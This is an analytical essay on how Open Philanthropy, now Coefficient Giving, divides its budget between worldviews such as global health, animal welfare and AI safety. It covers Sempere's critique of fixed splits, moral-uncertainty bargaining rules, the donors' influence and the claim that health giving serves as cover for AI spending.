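People can also easily confuse the chance of a catastrophe with the chance that a grant prevents one. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe and $1 billion removes 0.01% of that risk. The chance that the money averts a catastrophe is then only 1 in 20,000. Chappell's label of "long shots" fits this case because it describes the grants. Coefficient Giving's label describes the events, so it could lead a donor to think that even people who fund AI safety consider the danger remote.

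The belief that advanced AI will arrive soon could be a separate worldview by Karnofsky's definition. Coefficient Giving already has a team, led by Claire Zabel, that looks for projects worth funding if very capable AI is only a few years away. But a fifth share of the budget would represent this belief poorly, because someone who held it would also want the health, science and animal programmes to spend their money differently.

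## Does a fixed split leave every worldview worse off than a trade would?

Even a fair split between well-drawn worldviews can waste money if it stays fixed while the best opportunities in each area change from year to year. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Nuño Sempere (2023) argued that a funder who gives each cause the same amount every year could get more of everything by moving money between causes. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change in which at least one side gains and nobody loses.

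### Sempere's example

Sempere measures the good done by two causes in imaginary units, greens and reds. In the first year, the funder's last green grant produces 10 greens, and the same money could have bought 2 reds. The last red grant produces 3 reds, and the same money could have bought 5 greens. If these choices were right, a green is worth more than 0.2 reds and less than 0.6.

In the second year, the green opportunities get worse and the red ones get better, but the budgets stay the same. Suppose the last green grant now produces only 4 greens, and the same money could have bought 4 reds. The funder is now acting as if a green were worth at least one red, which contradicts the first year's choices. It would have done better to move one grant's worth of money each year:

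| | Greens | Reds |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1: move the money from red to green | +5 | −3 |
| Year 2: move the money from green to red | −4 | +4 |
| Total | +1 | +1 |

The swap is better for both causes however many reds a green is worth, which is awkward for anyone who defends separate budgets by saying that the worldviews have no common scale.

Sempere thought that Open Philanthropy had made this mistake. As evidence, he quoted a passage from its 2018 update that gives each bucket its own standard for deciding whether to grant money now or save it. But he called the scheme he was criticising a simple version, and admitted he had little insight into how Open Philanthropy really worked.

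### Can each worldview solve the problem alone?

One reader replied that the problem comes from fixing the budget for each year, and that a funder with a single worldview would face it too. The remedy is to allow each worldview's budget to be moved between years. In the example, spending one grant's money a year early would gain the green side 5 greens and lose it 4. Saving one grant's money for a year would gain the red side 4 reds and lose it 3. Both sides would end up where Sempere's swap would have left them, without trading with each other.

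Open Philanthropy's plan partly allowed buckets to move spending between years. The 10% for "straightforward charity" consisted of 5% of Open Philanthropy's giving each year and 5% of all its capital, which could be spent whenever it would do the most good. GiveWell could choose to spend the capital portion in as little as five years or over more than 50, and it chose a pace near the fast end. The passage that Sempere quoted therefore describes part of the solution, since a bucket that can save is not stuck with the same budget every year.

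Open Philanthropy still wanted fairly stable budgets for each cause. These budgets helped specialist staff plan and removed the need to compare every grant with the alternatives in every other field. It also intended to spread large budget changes over several years.

At Karnofsky's rate of diminishing returns, where ten times the money does twice the good, a funder loses little by keeping this stability. Suppose AI grants would do twice as much good this year as the same grants next year. The best plan would spend 73% of the two years' money this year, but it would do only 2.4% more good than an even split. To match that with even budgets, the funder would need about 8% more money, or $80 million a year on an annual AI budget of $1 billion. If ten times the money did five times the good, the best plan would do 11% more good than the even split.

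Sempere guessed that better methods for comparing causes would cost less than $10 million, which would be little compared with the sums at stake. The harder problem is getting estimates good enough to show which year's grants are better. He thought these methods were well developed in global health but "very rudimentary" for speculative longtermist work.

In his other example, every animal except one koala has died. A funder with a fixed share for animals would spend all of that share on the koala, however many people the money could help. Another reader answered that this happens only if the buckets belong to causes. People who give moral weight to animals also care about humans, so the money in a bucket for their worldview would go to helping humans once there was little left to do for animals.

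That answer works less well for AI, because Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk worldview is close to being a cause. If AI turned out to be safe, the catastrophic-risk staff would probably look for the next catastrophe to prevent, even if bed nets had become a better way to protect the same people.

### A loan from health to AI

A worldview can't bring its own spending forward forever. Once the AI team has used up its share of the capital, it can spend more only if another team gives or lends it money. Suppose the AI staff think that a dollar this year does as much good as two dollars next year, while the health staff value the two equally. The AI team borrows $50 million now and repays $75 million next year. In millions of next year's dollars, the gains are

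AI: 2 × 50 − 75 = 25,

health: 75 − 50 = 25.

Any repayment between $50 million and $100 million would leave both sides better off.

The AI team would accept these terms only if it had no money of its own left. If it could draw $50 million early from its own future share, it would give up that sum plus a year's investment return, or $53.5 million at 7%. The AI team would then gain $46.5 million and the health team nothing.

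The loan can easily go wrong because nobody enforces it. Both teams work for the same organisation, and the donors can change either budget. When the repayment falls due, the AI staff may say that the danger has become more urgent and ask for another year. At the same interest rate, the debt would grow to about $380 million after five years. The health staff should refuse to lend if they think the chance of repayment is below two-thirds.

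The reader who proposed moving money between years also raised this worry. People who become more alarmed about AI each year might keep borrowing from farm animal welfare, promising to repay when they feel calmer. But the separate budgets exist partly to protect other causes in case those people are badly wrong, so the amount they may borrow can't depend on their own alarm. The reader suggested that they say in advance which events would make them more or less worried. This would need much new work, and the scheme would no longer be simple.

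The repayment might also be worth little when it arrives. After an AI catastrophe, there may be nobody left to repay or to help. If advanced AI goes well, poor countries may become so much richer that $75 million buys less health than $50 million does now. That possibility is one of Coefficient Giving's reasons for spending its health money sooner. If the health staff came to think that a dollar now is worth $1.60 next year, they would need at least $80 million back. If they valued a dollar now at $2, as the AI staff do, no loan could benefit both sides. The AI staff can therefore borrow only from colleagues they haven't persuaded of their forecasts.

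Some trades involve no waiting. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes Kathleen, who must decide how to use her career and her savings. One moral view she finds plausible favours climate change research, and the other favours donations to global health. She can satisfy both views better by giving more of her working hours to the first and more of her money to the second than by splitting each in proportion.

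Teams within a foundation could make a similar trade. Coefficient Giving's AI team is short of staff, so it could give the health team some of its budget in return for time from experienced recruiters, lawyers or generalist grantmakers. The trade would be limited, because an expert on malaria can't easily take over grants for AI research.

### The deals of 2018

Open Philanthropy had planned for trades of this kind five years before Sempere's post. Its update described, under the heading "deals and fairness agreements", a possible agreement between longtermists and near-termists about the risk that civilisation permanently collapses in the next 100 years. The longtermist buckets would get more than their original share if the risk seemed to rise above X%, and the near-termist buckets would get more if it seemed to fall below Y%.

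Both sides could want such a deal before they know how dangerous the world is. Suppose that a dangerous world and a safe one are equally likely, that longtermists think a dollar does three times as much good in the dangerous one, and that near-termists value a dollar equally in both.

| | Dangerous world: longtermist / near-termist share | Safe world: longtermist / near-termist share |
|---|---|---|
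| Fixed split | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Deal | 70 / 30 | 20 / 80 |

Near-termists now get 55 on average instead of 50. Longtermists get 20 more in the dangerous world, a gain they value at 60, and 30 less in the safe one, a loss they value at 30. Averaged over the two worlds, they gain 15.

The example assumes that longtermists value money more when the risk is higher. In Thorstad's simple model they wouldn't, because if the level of risk persists, removing a tenth of the risk is worth the same whether that level is high or low. The deal makes sense for a longtermist who expects the danger to pass, and a better trigger would account for how long the danger is likely to last.

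Under a fairness agreement, the funder honours the deal that the two sides would have made behind the veil of ignorance, before anyone had studied the major risks. Longtermists get more money if the risks turn out to be greater, or the opportunities to reduce them better, than people would have guessed then.

Open Philanthropy gave no values for X and Y, and did not say how much money would move. It said it was unsure how to identify these agreements, and considered a spreadsheet in which staff would enter their judgements about who should benefit. It doesn't seem to have published any thresholds since.

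Without thresholds, nobody can show that AI progress should have triggered a transfer. Even with thresholds, the sample deal might not have triggered one, because faster progress brings the danger closer but doesn't necessarily make a collapse within 100 years more likely. If all of Ord's 10% risk from AI moved into the next decade, the risk for the century would still be 10%, and the longtermists would get no extra money when they most wanted to spend it.

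AI has a stronger claim to funding under the fairness agreement, because the speed of AI progress and the new scope for safety experiments were both surprises that should have moved money to longtermists. But Open Philanthropy already expected longtermist giving to receive at least 50%, partly because of its views on AI, so only what it has learned since 2018 could justify a further increase. The AI safety field also has far more money than it did then, which weakens the argument that other funders neglect it.

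AI's share of all giving rose in 2025. But when nearly every budget is growing, a transfer may only slow one team's growth, and outsiders can't see that in the totals.

### One bar for every fund?

Sempere preferred that the funder estimate how much it values results in different causes, then divide its money so that the last dollar spent on each does equal good. Coefficient Giving describes almost the same ideal in its 2026 letter, but says it has applied this only "sometimes across cause areas".

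Applying it everywhere would require a common scale, which Coefficient Giving doubts exists. Yet every zero-sum decision it still makes between worldviews implies an exchange rate. For example, if saving a life with bed nets costs $5,500, moving $10 million from bed nets to AI safety gives up about 1,800 lives, so whoever approves the move must think the AI grants are worth at least that much. If Coefficient Giving recorded these rates, it could check whether they changed from year to year without good reason.

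Even perfectly consistent rates would improve only the last grants in each area. According to the letter, many of Coefficient Giving's best grants were far above its bar, and existed only because staff had first recruited a founder or helped start an organisation. A team may do more good by spending its time on such projects than by repeatedly adjusting the boundary between budgets.

### How much would formal rules give AI?

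Philosophers have proposed more exact ways to divide resources among moral views. Lloyd compares several of them in a case that fits AI well. A donor has 60% credence in a view that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Each view implies that a dollar spent on its own cause does five times as much good as one spent on the other's. Suppose AI safety is the best way to help future generations, and returns do not diminish.

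One rule is to maximise expected value across the two views. If h% of the money goes to health, the result scores 100 + 4h on the health view and 500 − 4h on the other. Weighting these scores by credence gives

0.6 × (100 + 4h) + 0.4 × (500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h.

This is highest when h is 100, so AI gets nothing. The calculation assumes that the two views have the same amount at stake. If the AI view has more than 1.5 times as much at stake as the other view, AI gets everything.

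Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its credence. Here 60 delegates represent health and 40 represent AI. They negotiate, then vote believing that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to compromise. The option with the most votes actually wins, so chance can't select something that almost nobody wanted.

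If each delegate votes for her own cause, health wins by 60 to 40 and AI gets nothing. If the delegates agree to divide the money in proportion to their numbers, AI gets 40%. Both sides prefer this split to the supposed lottery when returns diminish, but like the two equally when they don't.

*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) models imagined representatives of each view bargaining over the outcome. Each view's gain is measured against what it would get if the talks failed, then raised to the power of the credence in that view. The representatives settle on the outcome where the product of these terms is highest. If failure means the worst outcome for each side, the product is h^0.6 × (100 − h)^0.4, where 100 − h is the percentage that goes to AI. It is highest at h = 60, so AI gets 40%.

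This result changes if one side dislikes risk. Lloyd supposes that, on the health view, the value of health spending rises with the square root of its share, and that if the talks fail, a lottery decides who gets the money. The health side then settles for about half the money rather than risk getting none, and AI gets the other half. Lloyd sees no reason why AI should gain from the health side's caution.

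Lloyd proposes treating the views as property owners instead. Each owns a share of the money equal to its credence, and trade is voluntary. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, also gives each view resources in proportion to credence. Lloyd acknowledges that Karnofsky's posts had sketched some of the same ideas. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, developed the approach further and noted that Moskovitz and Tuna's giving appears to follow the proportional rule.

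| Rule | AI's share if both views have equally much at stake | AI's share if the AI view has 1,000 times as much at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the more credible view | 0% | 0% |
| Maximise expected value | 0% | 100% |
| Parliament, if each delegate votes for her own cause | 0% | 0% |
| Parliament, if the delegates agree to split | 40% | 40% |
| Bargaining | 40% | 40% |
| Bargaining, if the health side dislikes risk | 50% | 50% |
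| Property rights, before any trade | 40% | 40% |

The larger stakes change the allocation only under the expected-value rule. Under the bargaining rule, multiplying one side's scores by 1,000 multiplies every possible product by the same amount, so the best outcome stays the same. Longtermists would call this a flaw, but Kaczmarek and colleagues count it as an advantage, because a view with low credence can't take over the budget just by implying that vastly more is at stake.

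The property-rights approach supports something close to Coefficient Giving's present policy of dividing money by credibility, but it requires that the worldviews be free to trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate why with a donor torn between a view that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she funds both fertility treatment and contraception, the effects cancel out. Spending everything on bed nets would be better according to both views. The same could happen with AI if a near-termist paid to bring useful AI sooner while a longtermist paid to delay it. Both might prefer to fund safety research that makes AI less dangerous without slowing it down.

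Sempere worried that bargaining would produce "dangling" exchange rates, which depend on how stubborn or skilful each negotiator is. Property rights remove some of this arbitrariness by fixing what each side owns if the talks fail. To divide the gains from a trade, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a rule that favours equal gains. In the loan from health to AI, a repayment of r million dollars gives a product of

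(100 − r) × (r − 50),

which is highest at $75 million, the sum in the example. The starting shares still depend on the funder's credences, so the approach is only as fair as those judgements.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of the expected-value rule. One of their objections to their bargaining rule is that, in a case like this one, it treats splitting the money and tossing a weighted coin for all of it as equally good. Few people who want to divide $1 billion between health and AI would be just as happy to bet the whole sum. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an "open question" which approach is better.

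Their other main objection is close to Sempere's. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny is equally torn between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to efforts to prevent extinction. Common-sense morality is much more concerned with the first choice and utilitarianism with the second. If she bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a coin for each, and the average result scores 0 on both views. If she bargains over them together, she refuses to kill and gives the money to preventing extinction, which scores 9 out of 10 on both.

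A funder that settles each year's budget separately can miss compromises in the same way. Newberry and Ord accept that separate decisions can produce a sequence that is worse than some other sequence by every view's standards. Making all the decisions at once would avoid this, but nobody can plan a lifetime of decisions in advance. A foundation could negotiate several years' budgets at a time, with written rules for reopening the deal if AI progresses faster or slower than expected. It would have to choose those rules before it knew which side they would favour.

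## Do the splits follow a principle or the donors' preferences?

Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published rules of this kind, so critics can suspect that its donors choose the shares and that the theory only justifies them afterwards. Nobody can derive the 50% for longtermist giving, the 10% for straightforward charity or AI's present budget from the published theory. In the 2018 example of two worldviews, the share for the one with more at stake ranged from 12% to 99.6% depending on the method, so the theory fits almost any budget and can't explain why the funder chose this one.

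If the donors' preferences settle the splits where principle doesn't, arguments about the size of the future or the quality of the evidence matter only to the extent that they change Dustin Moskovitz's and Cari Tuna's minds.

### How Open Philanthropy set the shares

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had little need to divide its money between causes, because it had enough for every grant that met its standards. Karnofsky admitted that it had not worked out much detail about how to diversify. Staff funded a cause until further grants seemed to achieve much less, or clearly less than the money could do elsewhere. They accepted "reasonably strong" grants in causes that looked especially promising or neglected, and held other causes to a higher standard. AI's budget therefore depended mainly on how many good grants the staff could find.

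The January 2018 update proposed a procedure for dividing larger sums in the future. Staff would list the possible buckets and describe the best grants each could make at different budgets. Everyone interested would then write down how they would divide the money, along with a plan for total giving over the next few years. They would discuss their differences, summarise the main disagreements, and perhaps enter their judgements in a spreadsheet that showed the median share for each worldview. The funders of Good Ventures would then "make the final call". This procedure collects opinions, and it could produce a budget even if no two people had the same reasons.

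The 10% for straightforward charity came about in much this way. The update's author admitted that he had no very satisfying explanation of why the allocation mattered. He thought less than 1% was clearly too little, more than 50% was clearly too much if other grants could do far more good, and around 10% seemed reasonable. The other board members, who included Moskovitz and Tuna, shared his intuition but generally not his reasoning, so the board probably didn't derive the number from a principle.

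Open Philanthropy applied the 10% quite carefully. To set the 2017 grant for GiveWell's top charities, it took 5% of the year's giving and added the amount that GiveWell had chosen to draw from a separate reserve. It subtracted what it had already promised for GiveWell's own costs and for developing new charities, checked that the result was not too far from the previous year's, and rounded it to $75 million. Anyone with the inputs could repeat these steps, but nobody calculated the starting percentage.

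Open Philanthropy expected to keep funding some policy and scientific work that was not the best choice by any worldview's standard, partly because of inertia, the preferences of specialist staff and a wish to see results within a reasonable time. Such habits favour whatever a funder is already doing, which now includes a great deal of AI work.

Coefficient Giving still had no formula in 2025. The documents therefore support the claim that judgement set the shares, but they don't show whose. Under the 2018 procedure, staff gave their views first and the donors made the final decision. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published the staff's medians, which would show how far staff and donors differed.

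### Would better estimates move the money?

If a principle governs the split, strong new evidence about one cause should change that cause's share. Ariel Simnegar, who had no connection with Open Philanthropy, tested this in 2023 by arguing that most of its near-termist money should go to animal welfare, which had been getting an average of 17% a year.

In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave the research group Rethink Priorities $315,500 to study how much the welfare of different animals matters, partly to inform its own choices between causes. Simnegar used the results to estimate that campaigns against cages for hens do about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities.

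A funder could object that pleasure and pain are only a small part of what makes a human life go well. But even if they are only 1% of what matters, the campaigns are still 10 times as good. The same is true if a unit of human welfare counts 100 times as much as a unit of a hen's. The human charities come out ahead only if the two objections together divide the figure by more than 1,000. If both apply at these strengths, for example, the campaigns do a tenth as much good:

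1,000 ÷ 100 ÷ 100 = 0.1.

Simnegar asked Open Philanthropy how much weight it gave to pleasure and pain, how much more it valued human welfare, and what would persuade it to put animals first.

Oehlsen, who then led grantmaking for global health and wellbeing, replied that the gap was within one order of magnitude, not three. She thought the next animal grant would be only about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in the analysis behind Simnegar's figure, because Open Philanthropy had already funded many of the best campaigns. Open Philanthropy also used lower moral weights than Rethink Priorities and assumed a narrower range between the best and worst lives. She considered a tenfold gap well within the margin of error.

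She did not give precise figures or answer Simnegar's three questions directly. She was wary of publishing numbers that Open Philanthropy was so unsure of, in case people gave them too much weight. She also said Open Philanthropy had separate standards for animal and human grants, and had not decided whether the last dollar spent on each should do equal good.

With a tenfold margin of error, almost any split of the budget could be the best one. The table shows the best share for animals at Karnofsky's rate of diminishing returns, starting from the actual split of 17% for animals and 83% for humans.

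| Good done by the last dollar for animals, compared with the last dollar for humans | Best share for animals |
|---|---|
| One tenth as much | 0.8% |
| One third as much | 4% |
| Equal | 17% |
| 3 times as much | 50% |
| 10 times as much | 85% |
| 1,000 times as much | 99.98% |

The existing split is the best one only if the last dollar does the same good in both areas. Uncertainty is a fair reason not to jump to 85% in a single year, but it doesn't favour 17% over 4% or 50%. One reader noted that Open Philanthropy had opened six new programmes for human welfare in recent years, which would be hard to close if it later decided that animals should get more.

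Carl Shulman, who was not speaking for Open Philanthropy, defended its decision not to adopt Rethink Priorities' figures, arguing that a funder can value research without accepting its conclusions. He also thought that Rethink Priorities had largely built its conclusion into the method by fixing the value of a human and measuring animals against it. This is the problem of units that Open Philanthropy had described in 2018. It is a serious objection, but it doesn't justify the 17%. Simnegar's follow-up, *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, pointed out that Shulman himself preferred animal welfare to the other near-termist grants at the margin, because so few funders support it. Another critic had proposed counting neurons instead, and still found animal charities about ten times as good as human ones.

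The exchange suggests that a longtermist who shows that AI grants are 1,000 times as good as bed nets should not expect funding to shift towards AI, because these two areas also have separate standards. Oehlsen did say that Open Philanthropy would probably change its allocations if it became confident that it should equalise returns and found that they differed greatly. But it would first have to settle the philosophical question, and it would give staff plenty of notice.

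Separate standards can also protect AI funding from unwelcome research. Open Philanthropy sponsored a contest for arguments that might change its views on AI. According to Shulman, most of the winners gave reasons to make AI a lower priority, but this didn't mean the institution had changed its views much. Its caution about new estimates therefore doesn't look like a simple preference for helping people over animals.

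### What the donors refused to fund

In 2024 the donors publicly overruled their advisers. Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of smaller areas and, by default, would not enter new causes in the near term. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. Good Ventures says it funded $575 million in grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2023, so the withdrawals probably came to less than $30 million a year.

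Good Ventures said that working in so many areas had "stretched us too thin", and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders felt more committed to. It also said that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, and that Good Ventures was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good. These reasons differ from the one a funder applying worldview diversification would normally have for dropping a grant, which is that other grants did more good by the same worldview's standard.

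It did not publish a list of the areas. A reader who knew of some of them listed wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as shrimp, and research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Alexander Berger confirmed that his staff had wanted to explore digital minds and that Good Ventures did not plan to fund that work.

Moskovitz wrote that money was not the scarcest resource, because each cause also took energy, attention and political influence and caused him stress. He did not want to take this on for work he only half believed in. He thought someone might yet persuade him to fund insect welfare, for example, but he would rather a donor who felt strongly about it took over. He had first tried to judge doubtful grants one at a time, but found he couldn't predict which ones he would regret. He also did not trust Open Philanthropy's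 judgement enough. Reputation was part of his concern, but he objected when readers treated it as the whole of it.

Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone had lost Open Philanthropy's funding for everything except the forum LessWrong, was the most persistent critic. He argued that staff could no longer recommend many of the grants they considered most valuable, and that the policy looked more like a blacklist than a narrower focus. He also thought that strange questions, such as whether digital minds matter, had attracted many of the talented people and independent donors who now support AI safety. Habryka had an interest in the outcome, but Berger agreed with part of his complaint, writing that Good Ventures had not deferred to Open Philanthropy in weighing the costs and benefits. Berger thought staff would disagree, however, about how much the new limits mattered.

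The withdrawal affected which grants were made more than how money was divided between worldviews. The total for farm animals did not change, so money that would have gone to shrimp could go to other farm animals. Some of the areas that Good Ventures left or declined to enter were in AI, but the AI budget more than doubled the following year. In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to consider digital minds again, along with a wider range of grants for right-of-centre AI policy. So the donors had been limiting which kinds of AI work their advisers could fund. A longtermist who wants a larger AI budget has little reason to complain about the total, but may have good reason to worry about the work it leaves out.

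### Three explanations for AI's growth

The shares might follow a principle, the donors' preferences or practical limits, such as a shortage of staff and of organisations to fund. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of AI giving from year to year.

| Explanation | AI giving should rise when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | the funder finds the case for AI work more credible, or its grants better | Open Philanthropy decided to expand its work on catastrophic risks, but published no new credences |
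| Preference | the donors become more worried about AI | Tuna came to feel the urgency, and Moskovitz wanted to give AI more of his attention |
| Practical limits | the field can absorb more money, or grantmakers can process more grants | Technical safety giving more than tripled after staff simplified the approval process |

There is some evidence that the splits follow a principle. Coefficient Giving (2024) reported that it had revised its priorities to expand work on catastrophic risks, so the later growth in that work followed a plan. But it published no figures that would let an outsider work out whether AI should then have received a quarter, a third or half of all giving.

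The pattern of growth in 2025 fits practical limits better than it fits growing enthusiasm for AI among the donors. Technical safety giving grew 3.4-fold, from $46 million to $157 million. The rest of the published AI figure, for security and fieldbuilding, grew only 1.6-fold, from $122 million to $194 million. Enthusiasm alone would probably have raised the two at more similar rates. Coefficient Giving thought better AI models had made technical safety research easier, and it had changed its procedures to move faster in that area.

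Older figures also suggest that the supply of grants mattered. By Simnegar's count, AI received most of Open Philanthropy's longtermist money in 2017, 2019 and 2021. This alternating pattern looks more like the effect of a few very large grants, such as the $30 million for OpenAI in 2017, than of a credence that rose and fell each year.

Practical limits explain 2026 less well. The shortage of grantmakers' time that Berger described in March can't have disappeared by September, yet by then AI giving was on course to almost triple. A funder that is eager to spend can make larger grants, and Coefficient Giving's $160 million for the research organisation Resolution was more than all its technical safety grants of 2025 combined. The limit that staff time puts on the budget therefore depends partly on how much the donors want to give, and Berger's March letter describes Good Ventures as eager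 to give faster.

Funding for GiveWell's recommendations surged in 2026, mainly because more money was expected. This is further evidence of the donors' influence on total spending. For the $1 billion to still be 10% of the year's giving, the total would have to be $10 billion. A one-off surge does not necessarily break the 2018 rule, because GiveWell could spend part of its share early. But the surge shows that health and AI funding can both grow quickly when the donors release more money, even if neither cause has become more credible.

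On this evidence, the donors decide how much money there is and can veto particular areas, while the supply of people and projects largely determines how fast AI giving grows. Worldview diversification explains why the health and animal programmes have stayed open as AI giving has grown, but not how large they are. This conclusion is tentative because the published AI figures that use a consistent definition cover only two full years and a forecast.

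### Is it wrong to follow the donors?

The simplest defence is that the money belongs to Moskovitz and Tuna. Several people made this point to Simnegar and to Habryka, and Moskovitz told Habryka that he was trying to act in line with his own values, not Habryka's. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the donors owe a grant to a particular cause, but it doesn't show that the theory explains the budget, which is what the critics dispute. Coefficient Giving also advises other donors and says it wants to help others as much as it can, so people may fairly ask how it reaches its recommendations.

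A better defence is that judgement without a formula need not be arbitrary. A judge who sentences a thief to two years can't prove that 23 months would have been wrong, but she can treat similar cases alike and give reasons that an appeal court can examine. By that standard, Coefficient Giving should be able to say what would make AI's share larger or smaller, and should respond similarly when the same kind of evidence favours animals or health.

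Berger's explanation is less demanding. He told Robert Wiblin that the reasoning behind many causes is compelling but "a little bit totalizing", and that he wanted to be able to make part of a bet without going all in. He did not think a funder should swing between giving everything to chickens and giving them nothing because of a guess about their moral weight. Wiblin found this intuitive but said that a rigorous philosophical justification had proved hard to find. Berger has also called his account of what he is trying to maximise "under-theorized".

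Refusing to go all in on AI is sensible for a funder who distrusts his own estimates. But as a rule for dividing money, it excludes only the extremes, so he could still give AI 5% or 95%.

The remaining defence is that advisers can constrain a donor even if the donor has the last word. In 2023, Good Ventures spent only about $4 million on additional areas that interested it, less than 1% of what it gave on Open Philanthropy's advice. But advisers learn what their client will accept. After the 2024 withdrawal, Berger said that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that might use up Good Ventures' limited attention. Some ideas would then never reach the donors, and donors and advisers would appear to agree more than they did.

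Tuna gives better evidence that the advisers have had real influence. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Stanford PACS, the university's centre for the study of philanthropy, she said that for most of her time as a donor her heart was in global health and development. She was glad that colleagues worked on AI safety, but did not fully share their urgency. She changed her mind as she watched AI improve and because she trusted the people closest to the work. She concluded that those with the deepest understanding should be "empowered to set direction", even when that takes the organisation somewhere less intuitive to her.

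If the split had followed Tuna's feelings, AI would probably have received less in those years. Her account comes long after the decisions, and she doesn't say what share she would have chosen alone. Moskovitz may also have cared more about AI than she did. In 2024 he wrote that AI safety deserved more energy and attention from him and Tuna in particular. Still, both Tuna and Berger, who was sceptical himself, describe supporting AI work before they felt its urgency. The donors seem to defer to their advisers on whether a field matters, but not always on which grants within it to support.

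### Do more donors make the split less personal?

Good Ventures is no longer Open Philanthropy's only important client. Berger wrote that Good Ventures was nearing the rate at which its founders must spend to give away their fortune in their lifetimes, which let Open Philanthropy turn to other funders. Those funders gave over $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of the total.

This weakens the charge that two people's tastes decide everything, but it doesn't make the overall split more principled, because donors can choose a single fund. Coefficient Giving applies worldview diversification only when a donor asks how to divide money across the whole range. The multi-donor funds that Tuna mentioned in the interview are for lead poisoning and for economic growth and technological progress, and a donor to either may never have considered AI.

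Suppose Good Ventures gives $800 million, 35% of it to AI, and other donors give $200 million. AI gets 28% of the total if none of the other donors' money goes to it, and 48% if all of it does. The overall share can therefore move by 20 percentage points without anyone at Coefficient Giving changing their mind about a worldview.

Good Ventures could adjust its own giving to keep AI at 35% of the total. It would have to give AI 44% of its money if the other donors gave AI nothing, and 19% if they gave AI all of theirs. Open Philanthropy raised this possibility in 2018, when it suggested that a funder might give more to worldviews that other philanthropists neglect. But a full adjustment would defeat the purpose of an outside donor who wants to fund AI safety. If that donor gave $1 million, Good Ventures would move $650,000 of its own money from AI to other causes. Coefficient Giving therefore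 has to decide whether its principle applies to one donor's money or to everyone's, and the explainer does not settle this.

New donors could help most with the areas Good Ventures won't fund. Moskovitz said his power came from the lack of other donors rather than formal control, and that he would be happy to leave the board or dilute his vote. Habryka doubted that this would be enough. He thought staff would keep considering Moskovitz's wishes even when they spent someone else's money, and advised any new donor giving more than about $200 million to set up a separate organisation. The outside donors together only just passed that sum in 2025.

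Moskovitz's offer is a good sign, but the problem Habryka describes can arise without bad intentions. A grantmaker who depends on one client for four-fifths of the money will hesitate to embarrass him. More clients could also make the organisation more cautious, since each may object to something different. Berger expects a "natural and somewhat appropriate temptation" towards caution as Coefficient Giving works with more donors, and says it must still be willing to make bets that seem weird.

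This question matters more for AI safety than for most causes. Berger warned in 2024 that relying so heavily on one funder was a structural risk, especially for work on catastrophic risks. GiveWell would still have many other donors if Moskovitz and Tuna lost interest in malaria, but nobody would be obliged under worldview diversification to replace their AI funding if they lost interest in AI.

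## Does global health giving serve as cover for AI risk spending?

Some critics think that funding malaria nets makes spending on AI look respectable. Most of them write about effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and whose main funder is Open Philanthropy. These critics make three claims, which they often don't distinguish. The first is that leaders support health charities to hide their interest in AI. The second is that health giving protects AI work from criticism, whether or not anyone planned it. The third is that the movement uses malaria nets to attract people and then moves them on to AI.

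If global health giving is only cover, a funder limits its AI funding to protect its image, and it should relax that limit as soon as AI risk stops being embarrassing. If the benefit to the funder's image is only a side effect, the amount given to health may have quite different causes.

### What the critics claim

The most detailed case that it does is Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023). As a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, she followed the movement's forums and websites for four years and drew on 4,836 documents. She distinguishes "public-facing" effective altruism, about the world's poor, from "core" effective altruism, about AI and other threats to humanity's future. In her view, the AI agenda was there from the start, "hidden in plain sight", and vague phrases such as "doing good" let both projects share a name.

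Several of the people she quotes treat health charities as a public face. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, said that the rest of the movement mattered only because it raised visibility and eventually brought people into "the actual plot". In 2015 he wrote that AI could not be the movement's public face, because only sending money to Africa was immediately recognisable as good. Jonas Vollmer, who helped run a fundraising group that put long-term causes first, said it was "just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities".

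Gleiberman also quotes Oliver Habryka, who said in 2021 that his main reason for not wanting the movement to focus entirely on longtermism was that it had made "implicit promises" to the outside world. She takes this as concern for public perception, but people can keep promises they regret for reasons other than protecting their image.

These quotations are good evidence that some influential people saw health giving as useful cover. They are much weaker evidence about Open Philanthropy's budget, because none of these three people set it. Gleiberman chose the documents for what they revealed about the movement's leaders and most committed members, so they don't show how common the attitude was. She also says she doesn't doubt that people in the movement sincerely believe they are doing good.

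Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group effective altruism and longtermism with transhumanism, the project of transforming human beings through technology, under the acronym TESCREAL (DAIR, *TESCREAL*). Gleiberman traces a similar history. Toby Ord, for instance, was working with Bostrom by 2004, before Ord founded a group that asked people to pledge a tenth of their income to fight poverty. This history helps explain why the movement took up AI so readily. But Ord could have cared about both causes, and he wasn't deciding how Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna would spend their fortune.

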